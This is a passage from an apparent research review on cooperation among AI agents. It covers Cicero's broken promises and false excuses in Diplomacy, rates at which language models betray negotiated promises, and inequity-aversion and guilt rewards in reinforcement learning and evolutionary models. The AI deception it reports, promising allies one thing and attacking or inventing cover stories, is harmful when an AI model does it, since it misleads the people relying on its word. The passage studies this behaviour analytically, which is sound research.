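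Members of Meta's team had already given their own explanation for Cicero's broken agreements. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes Mike Lewis, one of Cicero's creators, as saying that it was "designed to never intentionally backstab" and that "sometimes it changes its mind". In a Reddit question-and-answer session in December 2022, the team, posting as MetaAI_Official, wrote that Cicero might not follow through on what it had discussed but did not intentionally lie to mislead opponents.

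A change of plan can explain the troop-free zone. It is a poor explanation for the North Sea, because Cicero had agreed on the attack with Germany before it reassured England, and Park and colleagues make exactly this point. Even so, the order of the messages does not show which moves the planning module had supplied when Cicero wrote to England. The design left at least three openings for a false promise that no part of the system had planned as a deception:

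- The language model sometimes wrote messages that contradicted the plan, and the filter missed about a third of them.
- Cicero planned its own moves only for the current turn. For later turns, the intents came from a model that imitated people, so a promise about next year reflected what a human player might have planned.
- Intents contained only moves. They didn't cover what Cicero would do if somebody else attacked, or anything outside the game. When a player asked where Cicero had been during a ten-minute outage, it answered that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

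How much this matters depends on what counts as deception. Meta's defense is about how the system produced its messages. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than the truth, and they say explicitly that the system need not have beliefs or intentions. England was misled whether the message contradicted the system's plan or the plan changed afterward, but a designer would need a different repair for each case. Better filters would help with messages that contradict the plan, but would do nothing about a plan that changes after an accurate message.

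### Promises that the next plan drops

Cicero recomputed its intents every time it sent or received a message, and at the end of the turn it played the latest version. Suppose one of the fishing crews used the same procedure. It plans to hold back and truthfully says so. After the other crew replies, the first crew changes its plan and overfishes. It has broken its promise, even though each message matched its plan at the time.

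Cicero's earlier messages did have some influence on its final choice. It picked the move a with the highest value of

u(a) + 0.003 × ln τ(a),

where u(a) is the expected payoff and τ(a) is the probability that a human player would make the move after the same conversation. If Cicero had promised a move, τ would usually be higher for that move, so the second term worked a little like a consistency reward, except that it applied while Cicero was choosing moves and not during training.

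The term was very small. If 90% of people would make the promised move and 1% would make a particular treacherous one, the promised move gets a bonus of 0.003 × ln 90, or about 0.014, over the treacherous one. If payoffs are shares of the total score, from 0 to 1, Cicero would betray its partner for any gain above 1.4 percentage points.

An agent that changes its plan could still be honest in a weaker sense by announcing the change. With the standard payoffs, it has no incentive to do so, because the warning would lead its partner to overfish too and cut the agent's earnings from 4 to 1. Cicero's filter against messages that would hurt its position would tend to block such a warning for the same reason.

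Tying messages to plans also does less to encourage cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma than in Diplomacy. Two Diplomacy players who coordinate an attack on a third can both gain that same turn, so a planner that looks only for its own best move will often plan to cooperate and can truthfully say so. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, such a planner could truthfully promise only to defect, like the agents under a strict consistency penalty.

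### Measuring Cicero's broken promises

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports 24 new games in which two to four people played against copies of Cicero, this time knowing that an AI was taking part. A program translated each message into the moves its sender committed to and compared these with the sender's final orders, so that broken promises could be counted rather than only illustrated with examples picked from transcripts.

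| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Rate per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to people | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% |
| People to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| People to people | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

By this measure, Cicero was more reliable than the people it played. But the rates are shares of all messages, including small talk and questions, so they do not show what proportion of promises each side broke. Only about half of the cases the program flagged were real (a precision of 0.51), and it missed 29% of the real ones. It also could not detect the betrayal of a general alliance, because it only looked for specific moves. This limitation matters for Cicero's agreement with England about a troop-free zone, which is closer to a general understanding than to a specific order.

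The players had the opposite impression, marking 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies but only 7.1% of those from other people. However, they were poor judges, correctly identifying just five of the lies that people told one another. They also knew they were facing an AI, which may have made them suspicious, and a recipient can't tell a promise the sender later dropped from one the sender never meant.

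People lied to Cicero more often than they lied to each other. They labeled 273 of their own messages to Cicero as deliberate lies, or about 5%, compared with 45, or 2%, of their messages to other people. Cicero still won 20 of the 24 games. It could withstand the lies partly because its planning module considered both what a player had said and whether that player would gain by doing something else.

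Those victories don't show that honesty helps an agent win. In 180 further games among copies of Cicero, Wongkamjan and colleagues let three of the seven copies send messages and varied what the messages contained. Copies that sent messages about game moves, the most useful kind, gained only 0.2 more supply centers than copies that sent messages drawn at random from old games, a difference well within the margin of error. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centers. Cicero seems to have won mainly through tactics, and it might have won about as often with less honest messages.

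### Language models without special training

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that describes the board in text so that general-purpose language models can play without training on the game. In the main tests, the model under study played France against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. The researchers also tracked whether four models from 2025 kept their promises, over eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises in France's messages, and another judged whether France's next orders kept them.

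Average betrayal rates ranged from 35.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash to 51.2% for Kimi-K2, and depended heavily on what the model had promised:

| Share of promises broken | Not to attack | To stay neutral | To join an attack | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Mistral-Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |

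Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models keep promises that require little of them and break those that would limit their freedom. Some of the broken promises were probably mistakes, which would explain part of this pattern. A model can keep a promise of neutrality without giving any particular order, whereas a promise of support requires one exact order. The game rejected 6% to 14% of orders as invalid, depending on the model, and the judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise.

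The averages also depend on what each model promised. Almost half of Kimi-K2's promises were to join attacks, and all four models usually broke promises of that kind. If Gemini-2.5-Flash had made the same mix of promises as Kimi-K2 and broken each kind as often as it actually did, it would have broken about 40% overall. The difference in mix therefore accounts for roughly a third of the gap between the two models.

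These rates can't be compared with Cicero's much lower 0.76%, because one is a share of promises and the other a share of messages. The judging is also uncertain. When three copies of GPT-4o with different randomness settings labeled the same 50 messages, they agreed 84% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance. Copies of one model may also share errors.

One result hints that some models act as if bound by what they negotiate. OpenAI's o3 kept good relations with the other players even as its army grew. It outscored Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points when neither could send messages, but by a statistically insignificant 0.65 points when both could. Duffy and colleagues had suspected that good relationships made o3 reluctant to take its allies' territory. The smaller lead with messaging fits that explanation, but it could also mean that Kimi-K2 benefited more from messaging.

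These rates don't distinguish promises a model never meant to keep from promises it later dropped, because the judge saw only messages and orders. The software also has each model keep a private strategic diary. Comparing entries from before and after a promise could help tell the two apart, if the diary reflects what drives the model's moves.

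## Inequity aversion in the Cleanup and Harvest games

Agents may also learn to cooperate without exchanging messages if their training makes them care how their rewards compare with everyone else's, a preference economists call inequity aversion. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula for it in 1999, and economists have used it to explain behavior in many experiments, including those in which people share money with strangers. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) turned the formula into an intrinsic reward for reinforcement-learning agents. Later studies have confirmed some of the paper's results and disputed others.

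### Envy and guilt in a single round

In a group of N players, Fehr and Schmidt's formula gives player i the utility

U<sub>i</sub> = r<sub>i</sub> − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(r<sub>j</sub> − r<sub>i</sub>, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(r<sub>i</sub> − r<sub>j</sub>, 0),

where r is a player's payoff and both sums run over the other players. The weight α sets how much a player dislikes earning less than others, and β how much it dislikes earning more. Hughes and colleagues describe the two as simplified models of envy and guilt. This guilt depends only on payoffs, unlike Charness and Dufwenberg's guilt aversion, which depends on what the partner expected.

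With two players and the standard payoffs, an agent's utilities are:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | −4α |
| Defect | 4 − 4β | 1 |

Against a cooperator, an agent earns 3 by cooperating and 4 − 4β by defecting, so cooperating is better when β is above 0.25. Against a defector, it earns 1 by defecting and −4α, which is never more than 0, by cooperating. The agent therefore does best to defect on a partner that it knows will defect, however large the weights are. Unlike a penalty for broken promises, inequity aversion thus seems to protect an agent from exploitation in a single round.

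The agent usually has to guess what its partner will do. If it thinks the partner will cooperate with probability q, cooperating is better when

q > (1 + 4α) / (4α + 4β).

With β = 0.5 and no envy, q has to exceed 50%. Adding envy of α = 0.5 raises the threshold to 75%, because envy makes it worse to cooperate with a defector. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, finds the same dependence on beliefs in a general prisoner's dilemma. The paper also shows that when players value their partner's payoff and the fear of being exploited outweighs the temptation to defect, mutual cooperation and mutual defection can both be stable, even with identical payoffs and accurate beliefs about how altruistic people are. A group can therefore get stuck defecting even if all its members would prefer to cooperate.

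### Comparing rewards that arrive at different times

In a game with many steps, agents rarely receive their rewards at the same time. Suppose two agents take turns picking apples, so that each gets one every second step. They earn the same overall, but if their rewards are compared step by step, one or the other is ahead by 1 on every step. If one agent picks an apple every second step and the other never gets any, the same comparison shows a gap on only half the steps.

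Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals that fade over time. At each step t, agent i's total becomes

e<sub>i</sub><sup>t</sup> = γλ e<sub>i</sub><sup>t−1</sup> + r<sub>i</sub><sup>t</sup>,

where γ is the discount factor, which sets how much the agent values later rewards, and λ is a setting that controls how fast the total fades. The agent's training reward is its extrinsic reward for that step minus the envy and guilt penalties, with the totals e in place of the payoffs r. If γλ is 0.95, the gap between the agents that take turns settles at about 0.5, while the gap between the agent that eats and the one that doesn't grows to about 10. Each agent can see everyone's running total.

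The researchers got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. This β can be much smaller than the 0.25 needed in the prisoner's dilemma because a lead persists in the running total. With γλ = 0.95 again, an agent that eats one apple while the others eat nothing is ahead by 1, then by 0.95, then by about 0.90, and these leads eventually add up to 20. Multiplying by a β of 0.05 gives a total penalty of 1, which equals the reward for the apple.

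Hughes and colleagues tested guilt and envy separately in small games where two agents were in separate rooms and could affect each other only by pressing a button. Guilty agents often gave away their own uneaten apples, which could only lower their extrinsic reward. Envious agents pressed a button that removed a richer agent's apples but gained none themselves. Selfish agents had no reason to press either button.

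### The river and the orchard

The main experiments used two games, each with five agents that move around a grid and see only a 15-by-15 window of it. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it picks.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field and waste builds up in a separate river. Apples grow more slowly as waste increases, and each game starts with waste just above the level at which growth stops. An agent can leave the field to clean the river, but cleaning earns it nothing, so each agent earns more by staying in the field while another agent cleans.

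Harvest is closer to the fishery. An apple can regrow only if other apples lie within two squares. At each step, the chance is 5% if there are at least three such apples, 2% if there are two, and 0.5% if there is one. If the agents pick a patch bare, it stays bare until the game resets after 1,000 steps. Agents can keep the orchard productive by leaving some apples unpicked, but other agents can take the apples they leave.

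In both games, agents can also fire a "fining beam". A hit reduces the shooter's reward by 1 and the target's by 50, and a miss has no penalty. No agent receives the fine, so each hit lowers the group's total reward by 51, the value of 51 apples.

To check that both games were social dilemmas, the researchers trained defectors in Cleanup that could not clean and cooperators in Harvest that could not pick apples in sparse areas. They then compared what cooperators and defectors earned in groups with different mixes of the two. Their definition of a social dilemma is still in use, for instance in *SocialJax* (2025), a suite of test games for learning agents.

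### Guilt in Cleanup, envy in Harvest

Selfish agents did badly in both games. Inequity aversion helped, but each game needed a different half of it:

| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | Large gain in a group of five guilty agents, two of which did most of the cleaning | Small gain when all five agents were guilty |
| Envy | No gain | Large gain, even with one envious agent among five, but heavy losses to fines |

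Hughes and colleagues attribute the difference to what an agent can do about each penalty. In Cleanup, an agent that is ahead can quickly reduce its guilt penalty by cleaning, because this grows apples for the others to eat. Envy gives an agent a reason to fine those who are ahead, but a fine for eating apples doesn't make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, whether an agent is ahead depends on where the apples are at that moment, so guilt is an unreliable signal of which apples to leave. A fine can penalize an agent when and where it overharvests.

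The fines also make cooperation in Harvest very wasteful. Groups that included envious agents ate many more apples than groups of only selfish agents, but they lost a large part of the benefit to fines. Ostrom's groups had the same problem when members could fine each other but not talk.

A learning algorithm has difficulty connecting an action with a consequence that arrives much later, such as an empty orchard hundreds of steps after the agents picked too many apples. Inequity aversion penalizes an agent, or provokes others to fine it, while it is still overharvesting or neglecting the river. Delaying the intrinsic reward removed the benefit, both for guilt in Cleanup and for envy in Harvest. This is good evidence that inequity aversion works by providing early feedback, since a late penalty still lowers the total reward of an agent that stays ahead of the others.

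The paper's supplementary material offers a reason why guilt needs company. Suppose that in the short run a defector earns d and a cooperator earns less, c, and that a share s of a large group cooperates. The group's average is then d − s(d − c). A guilty defector is ahead of this average by s(d − c), so its reward falls to

d − βs(d − c).

This is less than c only if s is greater than 1/β. With β = 2, for example, guilt makes cooperation worthwhile only when more than half the group already cooperates, so it can sustain cooperation but not start it. The weight β here applies to payoffs in a single period, so it isn't comparable with the 0.05 used in training.

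According to Hughes and colleagues, guilt works in Cleanup because several agents learn to cooperate early in training. In Harvest, the agents first learn to pick all the apples, which makes guilt less effective but helps envy, since an envious agent learns to police others only if there are defectors to fine.

### Repeating the guilt result

The most recent repetition comes from Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, who used a different learning algorithm and let agents see the whole map. They chose the weights in preliminary runs and then trained new agents from scratch eight times. These are the group's total rewards in Cleanup, with 95% confidence intervals:

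| Agents in the group | Selfish | Inequity-averse |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 373 ± 206 | 820 ± 37 |
| 5 | 248 ± 198 | 964 ± 107 |
| 7 | 313 ± 193 | 345 ± 296 |

In the groups of three and seven, the best setting had no envy and a guilt weight (β) of 0.03, so these runs test guilt alone. The results confirm the original finding for five agents but suggest that the benefit is fragile, since it had almost disappeared with seven. Even in groups of five, the poorest agent earned 96, half the average.

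A larger β did not help, because when the penalty for being ahead was strong, the agents stopped eating apples entirely. Mohamed and colleagues attribute this to the running totals, which count only past rewards. An agent that has just cleaned the river has a low total, even though apples will soon grow for it. Any agent that eats in the meantime therefore appears far ahead and is penalized, which it can avoid by not eating.

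Hughes and colleagues had already listed this reliance on past outcomes as a limitation. Wei, Ogura and colleagues tried to remove it in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2022) by basing the comparison on future rewards. They trained pairs of agents in a version of Cleanup where attempts to clean failed half the time. Both agents became regular cleaners in nine of ten runs, compared with two of ten for ordinary inequity aversion. However, the new reward also made agents value each other's gains, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from using future rewards.

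Mohamed and colleagues tested that change by itself. They built agents that estimate each other's rewards instead of observing them, then added a prediction of what each agent would earn later. The prediction doubled the group's total reward in Cleanup, to 1,353. The poorest of the five agents earned 252, and they shared the cleaning fairly evenly. But when the agents could see only a 15-by-15 window, as in the original experiments, agents of the same design earned nothing. The prediction also sharply reduced the earnings of agents that observed true rewards, which had earned 573 without it. Each agent has to predict another's future rewards from the other agent's view, which covers a different part of the map, and the researchers think these predictions made agents perceive reward gaps that did not exist.

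*Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) changes how agents update their policies. In its four-agent version of Cleanup, two agents start near the apples and two near the waste, so the second pair would normally do the cleaning. With the new method, all four earned reasonably similar amounts.

### Disputing the envy result

Envy has produced worse results. Mohamed and colleagues trained seven inequity-averse agents in a similar orchard game with the same costs for firing the beam. The group's total reward averaged −1,935, compared with 211 for selfish agents. Only fines can push the total that far below zero. The confidence interval is very wide (±4,576), so a few very bad runs probably account for most of the average. The other runs weren't successes either, since a measure of welfare that approaches zero when agents earn nothing averaged 0.2,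 compared with 30 for selfish agents.

The original weights suggest how such fights can escalate. Suppose five envious agents have equal rewards and one of them is hit. It falls about 50 behind each of the other four, so with α = 5 its envy penalty on that step is about 5/4 × 200 = 250. Firing back reduces its reward by 1 and closes part of the gap. A selfish target has no envy to reduce, which may be why a single envious agent could police four selfish ones. Hughes and colleagues had expected the risk of retaliation to discourage punishers from fining each other. The two experiments also differ in group size, map and learning algorithm, and nobody has yet isolated which difference matters.

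Wei and colleagues also found no benefit in Harvest. Their two inequity-averse agents earned a combined 0.43 per step, compared with 0.49 for selfish agents, and left hardly any apples by the end. The comparison used one training run per method, and with only two agents there is little opportunity for policing.

Group totals in Harvest can also be misleading, because if one agent never learns to pick apples, the others can harvest sustainably more easily and the total rises. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* excludes such runs and notes that Hughes and colleagues did the same. In its comparison, inequity-averse agents scored 750 in Harvest, compared with 1,073 for agents rewarded for influencing others, but they led in Cleanup by 275 to 190.

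Inequity aversion can cause an agent to stop participating. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) trained ten agents in a version of Harvest where an apple was worth 0.5 to half of them and 1.5 to the others. The beam removed its target from the game for 25 steps instead of imposing a fine. The low-reward agents fell behind however they behaved, and the penalties for falling behind led them to stop moving. The high-reward agents then harvested the orchard sustainably because they had half as many competitors, although this looks like restraint in the statistics.

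Demir and colleagues' main remedy is to measure each agent against its own record. They replace the running total e with

(e − e<sub>min</sub>) / (e<sub>max</sub> − e<sub>min</sub>),

where e<sub>min</sub> and e<sub>max</sub> are the lowest and highest totals the agent has had so far. With this and two smaller changes, both kinds of agent took part in the harvest and fired at each other less.

### How free riders exploit guilty agents

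Hughes and colleagues write that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable" and that cooperation required a whole population of them. This seems to contradict the single-round calculation, in which a guilty agent does best to defect against a defector. Cleanup differs from the single-round game in several ways.

An agent in Cleanup cannot withhold cooperation from only a free rider, because if it stops cleaning, apples stop growing for everybody. Its guilt also depends on the whole group. Suppose a guilty agent's running total is 10, three other agents have 4 each, and a selfish agent has 20. The guilty agent is 6 ahead of three of its four partners, so its penalty is β/4 × 18, or 4.5β. The selfish agent's larger total doesn't reduce this penalty. The guilty agent can lower it by cleaning, but the selfish agent can then pick many of the resulting apples.

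Refusing to cooperate is also a worse fallback than in the prisoner's dilemma, where it is the best reply to a defector. *Social Influence* points out that in both Cleanup and Harvest, even exploited agents earn more than they would if everyone defected. A cleaner surrounded by free riders may therefore lose reward by giving up. Guilt also gives it no reason to fine them, because the guilt penalty is zero for an agent that has earned less than the others.

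Envy would give an agent a reason to punish overharvesting. In Harvest, when one of the five agents is envious, it loses reward each time it punishes another agent, while all five benefit from the healthier orchard. The other four therefore free-ride on its policing, even though it stops them from overharvesting.

Still, the need for many guilty agents is only indirect evidence of exploitation. When cooperation fails in a mixed group, the guilty agents may have kept cleaning while others ate, or they may have learned to stop cleaning, as the single-round calculation would predict. Only the first is exploitation, but either could leave the group with a low total reward. A direct test would place trained guilty agents alongside selfish agents they had not met in training and compare what each side earned.

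The protection in a single round also depends on equal payoffs. Demir and colleagues give an example in which two prisoners face the usual dilemma, but one has a previous conviction and always serves five extra years. The table shows years in prison as negative payoffs, with the first-time offender's first:

| First-time offender | Repeat offender cooperates | Repeat offender defects |
|---|---|---|
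| Cooperates | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| Defects | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

Suppose the first-time offender is guilt-averse and the repeat offender defects. If the first-time offender cooperates, it serves three years, two fewer than its partner, for a utility of −3 − 2β. Defecting would cut its sentence to two years but widen the gap to five, for a utility of −2 − 5β. Cooperating is better for it if β is above one third, and the same threshold applies when its partner cooperates. A selfish repeat offender can therefore defect safely and serve five years instead of six.

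Rescaling each prisoner's payoffs so that its worst outcome is 0 and its best is 1 removes this weakness. Each prisoner then gets 1 for defecting on a cooperator, 0.67 for mutual cooperation, 0.33 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. A guilty agent with β above one third still cooperates with a cooperator, but it defects on a defector because doing so earns 0.33 instead of 0 and no longer puts it ahead of the other prisoner.

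## Guilt computed from what a partner expects, and how it fares among agents without it

An inequity-averse agent needs only a record of who earned what. A guilt-averse agent must also estimate what its partner expected to earn, because it compares that expectation with the partner's actual payoff. Charness and Dufwenberg used guilt aversion to explain why people keep promises, and in 2007 Pierpaolo Battigalli and Martin Dufwenberg published a general formula for this kind of guilt. In 2020, a group at Deakin University in Australia built the formula into the reward of learning agents. By then, other researchers had begun using evolutionary models to study whether agents with guilt can survive among agents without it.

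### From an economic formula to a training reward

Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, started from the observation that inequity-averse agents had already learned to cooperate, while nobody had tried guilt based on beliefs. They took Battigalli and Dufwenberg's guilt term and subtracted it from the agent's own payoff. The training reward of agent i, playing with partner j, became

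r<sub>i</sub> − θ × max(0, φ<sub>j</sub> − r<sub>j</sub>),

where r<sub>i</sub> and r<sub>j</sub> are the two payoffs, φ<sub>j</sub> is the payoff that the agent thinks its partner expected, and θ is the agent's guilt sensitivity. If the agent thinks its partner expected 3 and leaves it with 0, the penalty is 3θ. If the partner gets 3 or more, there is no penalty.

Their test game was the Stag Hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can trap a hare alone. One hunter's payoffs are:

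| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 40 | 0 |
| Hunt hare | 30 | 20 |

This game favors cooperation more than the fishery does, because a hunter whose partner goes after the stag does best to join in. Hunting stag together and hunting hare together are both equilibria, but learning agents often settle on hare because it avoids the risk of hunting the stag alone.

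To compute φ, the agent keeps estimates of the probability x that its partner will hunt stag and the probability y that its partner assigns to the agent hunting stag. Psychologists call this sort of reasoning about other minds theory of mind. The agent then averages the partner's four possible payoffs, weighted by these probabilities, to get φ. If the agent is certain that its partner will hunt hare, for instance, φ is 30y + 20(1 − y), which is 25 when y is one half.

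After each game, the agent revises its estimates as follows:

1. It learns whether each player followed a cooperative policy, here hunting stag.
2. It works out what a purely selfish partner would have done, given y. With these payoffs, such a partner hunts stag if y is above two thirds.
3. It checks this prediction against what the partner actually did, and its confidence in its own predictions goes up or down.
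4. It moves x toward the prediction and y toward its own latest action. The higher its confidence, the larger both moves are.
5. It computes φ and the guilt penalty, and learns from the resulting reward.

In this procedure, the agent infers what others expect of it from its own last action and not from messages, so a promise would not change its guilt.

### How guilt removes the worse equilibrium

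Suppose the partner hunts hare and the agent thinks the partner expected 25. If the agent hunts hare too, both get 20, which is 5 less than the partner expected, so the agent's reward is 20 − 5θ. If the agent hunts stag, it catches nothing, but the partner gets 30, which is more than it expected, so the agent's reward is 0. Hunting stag is better when θ is above 4.

With an expectation of 30, the shortfall doubles to 10 and the threshold drops to 2. The threshold stays at 2 for higher expectations because they raise the penalties for hunting stag and for not hunting it equally, and only the difference between the two matters. A partner that expected 35, for example, is disappointed by 5 even if the agent hunts stag.

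An agent above the threshold hunts stag whatever its partner does, so when two such agents meet, the only equilibrium is the better one, in which both hunt stag. Nguyen and colleagues prove this for Stag Hunts in general, provided each agent thinks the other expects more than the payoff from both hunting hare. An agent that thinks its partner expects no more than that payoff has no guilt to avoid, so the expectation it attributes to its partner has to rise during training before guilt can affect its choice.

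In the proof, guilt rules out the worse equilibrium by making the agent willing to hunt stag alone. That willingness is also the method's weakness, because against a partner that always hunts hare, the agent would get 0 every time and the partner 30.

### What the agents learned

In the two-action game with the payoffs above, the researchers set θ to 200. At that sensitivity, a 1% chance that the partner expects an agent to hunt stag is about enough to make it do so. The researchers paired agents with every mix of initial tendencies to cooperate and compared their behavior after 500 rounds. Agents that revised y cooperated more than agents with the same guilt term but a fixed y, and the difference was largest when both agents started out mostly hunting hare. A plausible reason is that a single stag hunt raises y, which increases the guilt from hunting hare next.

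Agents also played in groups, matched at random for 5,000 rounds, with payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 1 instead of 40, 30, 20 and 0 (so a lone stag hunter now got 1). Groups of guilt-averse agents earned more than groups of "Pavlov" agents, which become more likely to hunt stag after a round in which both players did the same thing and less likely after a mismatch. In small groups, replacing just one Pavlov agent with a guilt-averse one raised the group's average reward.

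That is the closest the study comes to testing guilt among agents that lack it, but the test is easy because Pavlov agents adjust to whoever they meet and don't set out to profit from a cooperator. The study reports the group average, which can rise even if the guilt-averse agent does badly.

The remaining experiments used neural networks and games with many steps. On a 4-by-4 grid, two agents could take a hare or catch a moving stag, worth 4 to each of them, by reaching its square together. Selfish agents never learned to cooperate, but agents with inequity aversion or guilt did. These two kinds of agents did about equally well when they started next to the stag. When they started next to the hares, the guilt-averse agents learned faster, and those that revised y learned fastest. In a larger game, agents explored an island where a treasure was worth 10 to whoever picked it up and a dangerous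 beast was worth 300. Adding guilt to an existing exploration method led the agents to attack the beast together sooner, and it also helped in a version with four agents.

All of these agents depend on information that a real partner might not provide. They know the partner's payoff in every outcome, and at the end of each game they receive a label marking each policy as cooperative or not. On the grid, the label simply recorded what each agent had hunted. On the island, the researchers counted an agent as cooperative if it attacked the beast at least once. A fishing crew using this method would need to know the other crew's earnings and whether a given catch counted as holding back.

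The experiments also don't show whether the disposition carries over to new partners, because agents learned each game from scratch alongside the same partners the researchers then tested them with. The published algorithm uses the estimates of x and y to compute the reward during learning, so an agent that stopped learning would keep its habits but no longer respond to what a new partner expects.

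### The same guilt in the fishery

With the standard payoffs, defecting is tempting even against a cooperator, and guilt has more to overcome. If the partner cooperates, defecting leaves it with 0, so the agent gets 4 − θφ by defecting and 3 by cooperating (as long as φ is at most 3). If the partner defects, the agent gets 1 − θ(φ − 1) by defecting, for any φ above 1, and 0 by cooperating. These are the sensitivities above which it cooperates:

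| Payoff the agent thinks its partner expects | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | never cooperates |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

A sufficiently guilt-averse agent therefore cooperates even with a known defector, provided it thinks the defector expects a payoff above 1. Defectors could not exploit inequity aversion this way with these payoffs, but an agent can disappoint its partner's expectation no matter how low its own payoff is.

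The procedure for revising estimates could make this worse. A selfish player always defects in the prisoner's dilemma, so step 2 always predicts defection. Against an actual defector the prediction is always right, so the agent's confidence rises toward 1 and y ends up close to whatever the agent did last. If the agent cooperated last time, it now thinks the defector expected nearly 4, so with any θ above one third it has reason to cooperate again. If it defected last time, it thinks the defector expected about 1, and guilt gives it no reason to change. Which habit takes hold would depend on what the agent happened to try early on, and if that was cooperation, the defector could exploit it every season.

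A designer who wanted guilt to support promises would have to let messages influence φ, which gives partners another way to exploit the agent. An agent with a θ of 0.5 cooperates with a defector once it thinks the defector expects more than 3, so a defector would benefit from using cheap talk before every season to say how much it is relying on the agent. To guard against this, the designer could count only expectations that the agent created through its own promises, which brings guilt close to a consistency reward. The designer could also switch guilt off toward partners that show none, an option studied in detail with the evolutionary models.

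### Guilt that ignores the partner, and guilt that doesn't

Each agent in these models follows a fixed strategy instead of learning from a training reward. Occasionally it copies another agent's strategy, and it is more likely to do so the more the other's payoff exceeds its own. Strategies with higher payoffs therefore spread.

Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues (2017), in *Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated 100 agents that play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with one another. In their main example, cooperating costs an agent 1 and gives its partner 2. A guilty agent defects in the first round, pays a guilt cost g as a kind of self-punishment, and then cooperates for the other nine rounds. The study compares guilt that follows any defection with guilt that arises only if the partner cooperated or also showed guilt. The totals over ten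 rounds are:

| Player and partner | Guilt after any defection | Guilt only if the partner cooperates or shows guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty agent with guilty agent | 9 − g | 9 − g |
| Guilty agent with defector | −9 − g | 0 |
| Defector with guilty agent | 18 | 0 |
| Defector with defector | 0 | 0 |

When an agent's guilt doesn't depend on its partner, a defector earns more than a guilty agent against either kind of opponent, and in the simulations defectors took over no matter how large the guilt penalty g was. Even with g at zero, the guilty agent loses 9 against a defector, which gains 18. Defectors can therefore still exploit trained agents, even though those agents' final scores leave out the guilt penalty.

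Selective guilt changes the outcome. A defector now gets nothing from a guilty agent, while two guilty agents earn 9 − g each, so guilt has the advantage over plain defection as long as g is below 9. There is also a lower limit, because of agents that pay the guilt cost after every defection and go on defecting. Such an agent collects 18 − 10g from a guilty partner that takes its guilt at face value, and Pereira and colleagues liken it to someone who pretends to feel guilty. Guilt that changes behavior has the advantage over this strategy only if g is above 1. In general, with n rounds in which cooperating costs c and gives the partner b, the guilt cost has to satisfy

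c < g < (n − 1)(b − c).

This range narrows when guilt starts later. If the guilt penalty applies only from an agent's sixth defection on, the upper limit in the example falls from 9 to 4.

In the simulations, the successful range was much narrower than 1 to 9. Guilty agents were the most common type only when guilt reduced their payoff by about 1 to 1.5, or by 1 to 5 when cooperating gave the partner 4 instead of 2. Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2025) explain why in *The evolutionary advantage of guilt*. Once defectors are gone, agents that simply cooperate from the start do better than guilty ones, because guilt never reduces their payoff. As they replace the guilty agents that kept defectors out, defectors can exploit them.

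### Protection from the neighbors

Checking whether a partner feels guilty takes effort, and Cimpeanu and colleagues charge agents for it. They put selective and indiscriminate guilt into the same population, where only the selective kind pays the checking cost s. A cycle can then arise. Indiscriminately guilty agents displace selective ones because they save s, defectors displace the indiscriminate ones, and selective guilt displaces defectors again, provided that (in the ten-round example)

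g + 11s < 9.

The factor of 11 arises because a selective agent checks a guilty partner once but a defector in all ten rounds. With a guilt cost of 1.1, each check must cost less than about 0.72.

These results hold in populations where every agent meets every other, and indiscriminate guilt never became established there. The researchers then placed agents on networks where they interacted with and copied only their neighbors.

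On a 30-by-30 grid where each agent had four neighbors, selectively guilty agents dominated when guilt reduced an agent's payoff by about 1 to 8 and checking reduced it by little or nothing. Indiscriminately guilty agents survived in small numbers. They did better on networks where a few agents have very many connections, as in many real social networks. When cooperating gave the partner 4 on these networks, indiscriminately guilty agents became common at every combination of guilt and checking reductions in the study, and cooperation was higher than on the grid.

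Clustering explains the difference. Because agents copy their neighbors, cooperative types cluster together and mostly earn the rewards of mutual cooperation, while a defector surrounded by defectors has nobody to exploit. Clustering also supports some cooperation in networks without guilt, so guilt doesn't account for all of it.

An artificial agent could count on this protection only if it kept meeting the same few partners and most of them were of its own kind. An agent that negotiates with strangers on an open market is closer to the case where everybody meets everybody. In *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt*, an early version of the study, Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023) concluded that agents should be designed to have no guilt when a partner defects without guilt, or to get rid of it without losing payoff.

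### Recognizing one's own kind

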